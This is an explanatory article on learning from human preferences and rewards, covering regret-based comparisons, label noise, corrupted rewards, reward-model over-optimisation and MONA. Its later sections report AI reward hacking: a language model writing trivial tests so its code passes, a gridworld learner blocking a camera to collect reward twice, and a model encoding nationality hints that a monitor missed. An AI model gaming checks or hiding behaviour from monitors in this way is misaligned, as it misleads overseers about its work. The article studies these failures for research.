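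The proof relies on regret having a minimum of 0, which a clip reaches only if every action in it is the best available. These clips rank above all others, so the top of the ranking shows which actions are best in each state. Summed reward has no equivalent value that only such clips reach, since the clip with the largest sum may have just started in a favorable state.

Comparisons by regret also settle three things that comparisons by summed reward can leave open:

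- **Perfectly consistent raters and uncertain results.** Suppose the learner can take 0 for certain or gamble, with even chances of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is 11, both gambling clips beat the safe one, even the clip in which the gamble loses. If the win is 9, the safe clip beats both.
- **Episodes of different lengths.** If the corridor's reward changes from −1 to +1 per step, leaving becomes a mistake, so comparisons by regret change even when the clips are equally long.
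- **One-step clips and an unknown discount factor.** Someone choosing between a reward of 1 now and 2 five steps later should wait if γ is 0.9 and take the 1 if γ is 0.8. A regret-based comparison of the first step shows which.

These results depend on the strong assumption that a rater who judges by regret already knows which gamble is worth taking and how much future rewards should count. The learner can recover the best policy from such comparisons because the rater has, in effect, already worked out that policy.

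### How 50 people judged a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50 and ends the trip. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. Some squares contain a coin, which earns $1, or a roadblock, which loses $1. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

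The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The table shows each model's loss on comparisons it hadn't been fitted to, converted into the rough probability the model gave to a typical answer.

| **Model** | **Loss** | **Probability of a typical answer** |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
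| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start, rewards and end, each with its own weight | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them very well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes it easier to tell the models apart, but the gap between them may be different for clips drawn at random.

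The last row suggests that people's judgments fell between summed reward and regret. Judging purely by summed reward would put weights of 0, 1 and 0 on V\*(start), summed reward and V\*(end), and judging purely by regret would make them −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the money it made on the way, but they allowed for a bad start only about half as much as regret requires.

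Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the comparisons and calculated the best policy for each. Learning is harder with the regret model because V\* changes with the rewards, so the learner needs a new V\* for every reward function it considers. They approximated V\* with a library of policies. For each policy, they worked out in advance how often it would encounter each feature of the map, such as brick or a sheep. The policy's value under any new reward function is a weighted sum of these frequencies, which is quick to compute, and they used the highest value in the library as their estimate of V\*. They removed any policy that was optimal under the true reward, so the library didn't already contain the answer.

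With only about 18 to 90 comparisons to learn from, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's policies were usually slightly better. The summed-reward model did this well only with a second round of data. On the first round, its policies were always worse than moving at random, because the clips didn't show whether an extra move was good or bad. The second round was collected to fix this and included clips that ended at different times. The summed-reward model's disadvantage therefore comes partly from clips that don't establish which reward counts as zero, and partly from a wrong account of how people judge.

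### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but the designer assumes they judge by summed reward. Both models add up one number per step and put the totals through the same curve, so the designer can run the usual fitting procedure without noticing the mistake. The fitted numbers will estimate advantages, but the designer will optimise them as if they were rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* finds that this often does surprisingly little harm.

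If the advantage estimates are exact, using them as rewards does not change which policy is best, whatever the discount factor. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the best policy earns a total of 0 and any other policy earns less. The advantages are the true reward after potential shaping with V\*, so the learner can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state, without any reinforcement learning.

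Treating advantages as rewards can cause problems when the best action's estimate isn't exactly 0. In the corridor with −1 per step, going right has an advantage of 0, and going left from B or C has an advantage of −2. Because comparisons don't fix a zero point, the learner might estimate both numbers 1.5 too high, as 1.5 and −0.5. If it picks the action with the highest number in each square, it still walks straight out. But if it treats the numbers as rewards, it will pace between B and C forever, like a robot whose trainer praises it too much, because going right from B and then left from C earns 1 per loop.

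If the numbers are too low instead, every loop loses reward, so the learner hurries to end the episode. This is harmless in the corridor, but not in a task where the best policy is to keep going.

The paper tests this prediction on 90 small grid tasks, in which a program compared clips by regret. Optimising the learned advantages as rewards performed differently from picking the action with the highest learned advantage in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the method that did better was the one predicted from the loops. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each episode moved the best action's estimated advantage closer to 0 in most states, but didn't remove the bias entirely. In a separate test, Q-learning learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

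This may explain why the summed-reward model works so well in practice even if it misdescribes how people compare clips. It would also fit the Enduro result, since getting closer to another car earns no points but is a good decision.

### Contrastive preference learning

If comparisons reflect advantages, the learner may not need a reward model or a critic. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) fits the policy directly to comparisons.

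Their derivation uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the learner earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. In this setting, the best policy π\* and its advantages determine each other:

A\*(s, a) = τ log π\*(a|s).

Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret model, so that a clip's score depends only on the policy. Without discounting, the result is

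P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = p₁^τ / (p₁^τ + p₂^τ),

where p₁ is the probability that the policy would take all of clip 1's actions in the states shown, and p₂ is the same for clip 2. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions match people's choices.

Suppose that τ is 1 and that the robot goes from A to C in the first clip and from C to A in the second. A coin-tossing policy would take each pair of actions with probability 0.25, so it predicts an even split. A policy that goes right 90% of the time gives the clips probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01, so it predicts that the first will win 98.8% of the time. If people prefer the first clip, training moves the policy toward going right. The learner never estimates a value or bootstraps. The missing zero point isn't a problem, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, which rules out adding a constant.

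With unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, the method finds the best policy, but with limited data, many policies fit equally well. Halving both p₁ and p₂ doesn't change the prediction, so the policy can shift probability towards actions that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by giving the losing clip's score less weight, so that reducing both probabilities makes the fit worse. Direct preference optimisation is the special case in which both clips are single steps from the same state.

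In their preprint, Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. A program that had already mastered each task compared 64-step clips by regret. The main alternative was P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then learns values from it with implicit Q-learning, a TD method for fixed datasets. With a full ranking of 2,500 clips, contrastive preference learning had a higher success rate than P-IQL on all six tasks, by 8 to 13 percentage points. With 20,000 clips that each appeared in only one comparison, it did better on five. When the two methods learned from images and these sparser comparisons, they performed about equally well, but contrastive preference learning took 10 hours to train instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

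These tests favour the method because the comparisons exactly follow the regret model that the method assumes, and because a full ranking of 2,500 clips contains about 3.1 million comparisons. Results with real people were more mixed. Hejna and colleagues used existing datasets for two simulated walking robots, with 100 human comparisons for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. The table gives the robots' scores (higher is better). Preference Transformer is another two-stage method, with a larger reward model that can take earlier steps into account.

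| **Dataset** | **Contrastive preference learning** | **P-IQL** | **Preference Transformer** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, expert | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Two-legged walker, replay | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| One-legged hopper, expert | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| One-legged hopper, replay | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

Because they had so few comparisons, they first trained a model to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, then used its predictions as additional comparisons. They suspect the method did badly on the walker's replay data because one person had labelled it by following a fixed set of rules, which may not have matched regret. That is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on people judging clips by regret. Researchers continue to build on the method, for example in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

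### Inverse preference learning

A learner can also do without a separate reward model while keeping the summed-reward account. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, do this by running the TD equation backwards. TD learning observes rewards and looks for values that are consistent with them. Their learner starts with values and calculates the rewards they imply:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states.

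In the original corridor, where leaving earns 1 and γ is 0.9, the best policy's Q for going right is 1 from C and 0.9 from B. The implied rewards match the true ones, with 1 − 0 = 1 for leaving from C and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for going from B to C.

The learner alternates between two steps:

1. It adds up the implied rewards in each clip, predicts people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and adjusts Q to improve the predictions.
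2. It updates V from the new Q, using any off-policy method that would find the best policy if the rewards were known.

The learner still bootstraps, because the implied reward depends on its own estimate for the next state. It also needs a penalty on large implied rewards. Comparisons don't determine the constant, so without the penalty the implied rewards and values can keep growing. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the hopper's score on its replay data fell from 74 to 10.

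Hejna and Sadigh tested inverse preference learning on eight robot datasets with real human comparisons. On six of them, it did about as well as or better than their own two-stage method, with 20% fewer parameters. Its results also varied less between training runs. On the hopper's expert data, however, it scored 75, while the two-stage method scored 103. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that training can be less stable because the implied rewards and the policy change at the same time.

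### Making comparisons out of rewards

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) combines TD learning from observed rewards with learning from comparisons. Its algorithm, the Dual-Feedback Actor, uses essentially the same formula as contrastive preference learning to train the policy on comparisons. A person can compare whole clips or two actions in the same state.

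If the environment supplies numerical rewards, the algorithm makes its own comparisons:

1. It learns Q from the rewards, as an ordinary critic does.
2. It picks a stored state and the action it took there.
3. It finds the most similar other state in its memory and takes the action from that one as an alternative.
4. It marks whichever action has the higher Q in the original state as preferred, and trains the policy on the result.

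Khorasani and colleagues prove that training on comparisons can lead to the same policy as soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy method that learns from rewards. The proof requires comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with Q-values as the scores. The algorithm's comparisons don't meet this condition, because the action with the higher Q-value always wins. These comparisons show which action is better but not by how much, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the results.

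On six simulated control tasks, the Dual-Feedback Actor matched or outperformed soft actor-critic and fluctuated less during training. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance once comparisons agree with the best Q-values. But the comparisons in this experiment came from a critic that had learned from numerical rewards. The result shows that an ordering of actions can be enough to train the policy when a critic has already learned the values.

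The researchers also tested the algorithm without observed rewards, in a grid world where 40% of moves went in the direction opposite to the one chosen. It learned faster than methods that first fitted a reward model, and performed nearly as well as a learner that saw the true reward. A simulated panel of 500 raters decided each comparison by majority vote. If each rater had a 55% chance of choosing the better clip, the panel would be right about 99% of the time, so this feedback was much less noisy than most projects could afford to collect. The researchers report the same pattern with smaller panels, but none of their comparisons came from people.

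### Can people recognise a good decision?

Judging by regret requires more knowledge than judging by summed reward. Anyone can see that a car has scraped a wall, but a person judging a chess move by regret has to know how good the alternatives were. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their regret model will fit less well when raters lack expertise.

Their delivery game partly tested this. They designed it so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares, and regret still predicted the answers better. But the clips were only three moves long, everyone knew what each square was worth, and the researchers had removed the people who misunderstood the rules. Raters who watch an unfamiliar robot for two seconds don't have these advantages.

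The long-run estimates in people's comparisons save the learner work only when they are right. If raters are wrong about which decisions are good, the learner will copy their mistakes. In backgammon, for example, raters who preferred the experts' old opening move would have taught the learner the mistake that TD-Gammon corrected.

Showing people complete episodes from the same starting state can reduce this risk. If results are predictable, summed reward and regret rank these episodes the same way, and the rater only has to judge what happened. But complete episodes take longer to watch, and each comparison gives less information about which step mattered.

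What people judge may also depend on how the researcher asks the question. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. Christiano and colleagues told people to pick the clip in which "better things happen", which sounds more like a question about outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that encourage people to answer according to the preference model the designer has chosen. This could make their answers easier to interpret, but a rater who doesn't know which move is best still can't judge a clip by regret.

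## What happens to each method when the feedback is wrong?

Sensors give false readings and raters make mistakes, so both methods have to cope with some wrong feedback. The harm depends largely on whether the errors cancel out. When errors are random, the learner mostly just needs more data. But it also learns any consistent bias in the feedback, and the better it is at maximising, the more it exploits that bias.

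### Random errors

A noisy sensor at the exit of the corridor might report a reward of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, when leaving from C should always earn 1. Each reading pulls a TD learner's estimate too high or too low, but the errors cancel, so the estimate still centres on 1. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning allows this kind of noise because it only requires the average reward to stay the same.

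A learner needs more data when rewards are noisy. If it averages all its readings, its typical error is 0.1 after 100 exits and 0.01 after 10,000. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate keeps varying indefinitely, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Noise also worsens Q-learning's overestimation.

Random errors in comparisons bias the estimated scores instead of averaging out. Suppose A scores 2 more than B, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time, but 10% of the labels are randomly flipped. A then wins 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12% of the comparisons, or about 80%, and the model estimates a gap of 1.4. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 2.

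| **True gap** | **A should win** | **A wins with 10% of labels flipped** | **Fitted gap** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

The order survives as long as most labels are right. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would change no decision, but flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. If A truly beats B by 4 points and B beats C by 1, a gamble with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C is worth 1.25, which is better than B's 1. A learner that fits flipped labels for those two pairs values the gamble at 0.71 and B at 0.78, so it takes B. (The mistakes that the Bradley–Terry model expects are different, because they get rarer as the gap grows.)

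Christiano and colleagues accounted for flipped labels by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. A random answer is right half the time, so this is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels. The predicted chance of a win becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability plus 0.05, so it stays between 5% and 95%.

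The allowance mainly protects the learner from single slips. Suppose the model scores A 10 points above B and the person picks B. Without the allowance, the model assigns that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the correction moves each score by almost a full unit. With the allowance, the probability is 5% and the correction is less than 0.001. The assumed error rate has to be about right, though. If 10% of labels are really flipped, a model with this allowance estimates a true gap of 2 as about 1.65.

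### How often do raters agree?

Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how noisy real comparisons are. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists earlier agreement figures of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for judgements of helpful and harmless answers, and 60% for music. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared answers to 300 prompts agreed almost 80% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, with higher agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

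If every pair had a right answer and raters made errors independently, 71.4% agreement would mean each rater was wrong about 17% of the time. The error rate would be 11% at 80% agreement and 28% at 60%. These rates are all well above the 5% that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, although some of the errors will be on close pairs, where the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for them.

Raters can also disagree without either one making a mistake. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had people judge 120 pairs of answers and dropped one rater who agreed less with the rest. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who chose one answer as better. When both raters chose an answer, they usually chose the same one.

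People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 10 people to repeat comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. Differences in taste between people can't explain this, because each person was compared only with their earlier self. People were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%), though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

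Researchers usually reduce random disagreement by averaging several people's judgements. Broukhim and colleagues asked people to rate answers from 1 to 100, and estimated that only about a quarter of the variation in one person's ratings of written answers reflected differences between the answers. When they averaged the ratings of about nine people, that share rose to about three quarters. Most preference datasets have far fewer than nine judgements of each pair.

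### Are people more consistent when they compare?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently. Shah, Parekh and colleagues had tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

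| **Task** | **Error when comparing** | **Error when scoring** | **Time comparing** | **Time scoring** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
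| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People who compared items did better every time than people who scored them. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people. People don't seem to compare two items by first scoring each one, because then the two groups should have made about the same number of errors. Some of the time saved probably came from giving one answer per pair instead of one per item.

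Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a tighter test in which the same experts both compared and rated 150 Chinese paintings. On a scale where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each. But comparisons alone don't show which paintings deserve a 3 out of 5, so the researchers fixed the scale using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most.

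Comparisons aren't always more reliable than scores. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that ranking summaries was more reliable than scoring them for coherence, but not for repetition. Repetition is arguably easier than coherence to judge from a single text. A comparison also carries less information than a score, so it is worth choosing only if it is sufficiently less noisy. Shah and colleagues recommend first trying both comparisons and scores on a few items with known answers.

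### A wrong reward spreads to earlier states

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all point the same way. Suppose a faulty bumper in the corridor adds a reward of 0.2 whenever the robot hits the wall to the left of A. With γ at 0.9, hitting the wall forever is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 and so on, which adds up to 2. TD learning approaches this value gradually, because each new target for A includes the current estimate for A. The estimates for B and C then rise too, because a step towards A leads to a state with a higher estimated value.

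| **Square** | **Walk to the exit** | **Walk to the wall and keep hitting it** |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 1.62 |

One bad reading in one square has reversed the best action in all three squares. A robot in C, one step from the exit, will turn round and walk to the far end of the corridor. A fault of just 0.13 would be enough to cause this. Bootstrapping spreads the error, but learning from complete returns would lead to the same values because those returns would contain the same false rewards.

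Small reward errors do limited damage if the learner can't keep collecting them. If no reward in a ten-step episode is off by more than 0.01, no return is off by more than 0.1, and the policy that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the best policy. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* relies on this tolerance when it runs ordinary algorithms on approximate rewards inferred from comparisons. The bumper does so much harm because the robot can hit the wall any number of times.

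### A shared bias becomes part of the reward

Human comparisons can also be systematically wrong. Suppose raters treat every 200 extra words as worth 1 point, regardless of content. When two answers are equally good and one is 200 words longer, the longer one wins 73% of the time. The reward model learns to score it 1 point higher, which accurately reflects these raters' preferences. Hiring more raters with the same preference makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. A policy trained on this reward can gain a point by improving its answers or, more easily, by padding them.

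The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists favoring longer answers and favoring fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated longer answers higher, and that the effect was stronger when they read the answers than when they listened to them. Some longer answers may be better, so not all of this is bias. Language models trained on human feedback can also learn to tell users what they want to hear, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) treats as a case of human ratings being the wrong reward.

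Designers can turn some biases into harmless noise. The people in Broukhim and colleagues' study preferred whichever answer came second, but that preference favours neither answer if each comes second half the time. Shuffling the order doesn't remove a bias about length, because an answer is the same length in either position.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency was systematic in two preference datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If those raters had only been adding random noise, dropping them should have changed the averages much less. They may also have held different views from the other raters, in which case filtering them out removes opinions as well as errors.

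### Checking a reward from outside

A robot that gets a false reward from its bumper has no obvious way to detect the error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem by giving each state a true reward and an observed one, which may differ. Its examples include a program in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Another is an imaginary house robot that learns to stand in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

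If any reward reading could be wrong in any way, no learner can be guaranteed to do well. The house robot's reward for the shower may be false, but its observations fit equally well with the shower being good and the low reward for baking cakes being false. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy then has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst possible. They also construct cases in which a learner is told that only a few states are faulty and tries to work out the true rewards, but still does almost as badly as it could.

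An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reading is too high, the learner cannot use readings from other states to detect the error. Everitt and colleagues use an example with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, to show what a learner gains from information about a state observed elsewhere. At most one of the two states has a faulty sensor, which may garble anything the learner observes there.

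| **Learner** | **Observes in state 1** | **Observes in state 2** | **True rewards that fit** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the present state's reward | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Sees both states' rewards from either state | They are worth 0 and 1 | They are worth 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

For the first learner, either the 1 or the 0 could be false. The second learner would be wrong only if both sensors were faulty. More generally, a learner can find the true rewards if it can observe each one from a state that is certain to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as could be faulty. If at most one state could be faulty, three states are enough, because at least two will be right.

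Human comparisons can provide this kind of outside view. Someone watching clips of the corridor will prefer the one where the robot leaves to the one where it hits the wall, regardless of the bumper's reading.

But the proof assumes that errors depend on where the learner is when it receives a judgement, not on what is being judged. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. If everyone likes long answers, the majority will be wrong whether there are three raters or three hundred. Appearances that fool a sensor can also fool raters. When the robot vacuum cleaner covers up the dirt, its camera detects none, and neither does a person who watches the video.

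Everitt and colleagues also suggest that the learner pick at random from the states that look good, instead of always picking the one that looks best. If 50 states look good and the best-looking one is faulty, a random pick will land on the faulty state only 2% of the time. This works only when good states greatly outnumber faulty ones, and it means settling for less than the best state.

### Optimising too hard against a reward model

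A reward model makes mistakes even when every label is right, because it has to extrapolate to behaviour that nobody has compared. This produced endless Pong rallies when Christiano and colleagues trained reward models only on early comparisons. As the policy improved, it reached situations the early clips hadn't covered, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. They couldn't afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, in which the language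 model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

At first, both the fitted score and the true score rose. Then the true score peaked and began to fall, while the fitted score kept rising. The true gain followed simple formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α (not the step size here) and β depend on the reward model. The larger β is, the sooner the gain turns into a loss.

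For best-of-n, the gain peaks when d is α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, with made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the largest possible gain is 1, at a distance of 2, which means picking from about 150 answers. Picking from more reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

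Since the true score fell, the reward models must have made errors more systematic than random noise on the answers that scored highest. If the fitted score were the true score plus independent noise, with the true score and the noise normally distributed and equally spread, the true score would have kept rising, at half the rate of the fitted score.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

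With more data, a learner can safely optimise further, but the true gain rises very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a designer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

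Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The gain followed the same pattern, though less closely. A plain logarithm fitted about as well in some of their tests, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Neither group used human labels in these experiments, and a model standing in for a person doesn't reproduce the effects of careless mistakes, moods or the ways a person can be fooled.

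Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

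### Programmed rewards

Over-optimisation is one form of *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Reward hacking can also happen without a reward model, as it did with the boat in the lagoon. The program reported the points in that game accurately, but they were a poor measure of racing.

In a more recent case, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write tests for a piece of code and then write the code. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward went up, but it scored poorly on a separate set of thorough tests.

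The learner helped decide what the reward measured, so the reward was wrong even though a computer had checked every test result accurately and the second step had no raters to flatter.

### Limiting how far ahead the learner looks

Writing an easy test pays off only later, when the code passes it. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step* reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own. Their remedy is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The learner doesn't get credit for later rewards. Instead, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, and this approval counts as part of the step's reward. The two targets for a step are:

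ordinary Q-learning: r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)

MONA: r + approval

MONA sets γ to 0, as TAMER does, but does so to stop the learner from setting up a future reward that the overseer wouldn't endorse. The overseer provides the foresight, so the learner picks up only those long plans that look sensible to the overseer.

The clearest demonstration is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The learner gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends if a camera detects this. If the learner blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box and get the reward twice. Blocking the camera gives no reward by itself, but an ordinary learner does it because bootstrapping carries the later reward back to that step, just as it carried the false reward back from the wall. The MONA learner pushed in one box and stopped.

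In a third experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then used its summaries to decide on the loans. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch these hints. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made almost no difference to the results.

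The approval doesn't have to be very accurate, but it does have to be a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the reward it got as the approval, the hints about nationality came back, because summaries with hints led to higher rewards.

MONA has two main weaknesses. It doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just lists the expected outputs. In the corridor, it would stop the robot from walking back from C to reach the wall, but a robot already in A would still hit the wall if the false reward were larger than the approval for going right. MONA also keeps the learner from discovering good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once won a game with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder, and a learner that needed their approval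 would probably never have found it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but proposed it for later ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

Whether MONA works with realistic approval is uncertain. In most of the Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a policy known to behave well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the released data to confirm that an ordinary learner hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while a MONA learner with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. It then replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best learner trained this way never hacked the reward either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment,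 so it may not have learned enough to find the hack.

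## Which of these methods are used to train language models?

Developers of language models use both human comparisons and observed rewards, and some also use temporal-difference errors. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model fitted to comparisons of answers. Newer training often replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, for example by running tests on code.

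### An answer as a sequence of actions

A language model writes an answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the policy is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. The next state is the current state with the chosen token added, so it involves no further chance.

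The reward for an answer usually comes only at the end. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes an ordinary reward model as reading the finished answer once and giving it a single score. Earlier tokens get a reward of 0, apart from a small penalty that some designers add for drifting away from the original model. Training on a 1,000-token answer therefore uses one score to guide 1,000 actions. Chen and colleagues showed that feedback given once per episode can be much harder to learn from than a reward at every step.

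Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also do not determine the zero point of the score, so training methods measure each answer's score relative to the model's usual score on that prompt.

### Where TD errors come in

Early RLHF systems mostly used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). PPO makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. With a limit of 20%, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage above 1.2 times its old value does not further improve PPO's objective.

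PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, which predicts the final score from a partly written answer. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) combines the critic's TD errors into a weighted sum:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, up to the last token.

Here δ_t is the TD error for token t, and λ controls how much later TD errors count, much as in TD(λ).

Suppose a four-token answer to a maths question gets a final reward of 0 because its second token is a mistake. The critic correctly estimates the chance of a right answer as 50% before the mistake and 10% after it. With γ = 1, the advantages are as follows.

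| **Token** | **Critic's estimate before the token** | **TD error (advantage with λ = 0)** | **Advantage with λ = 1** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 (the mistake) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
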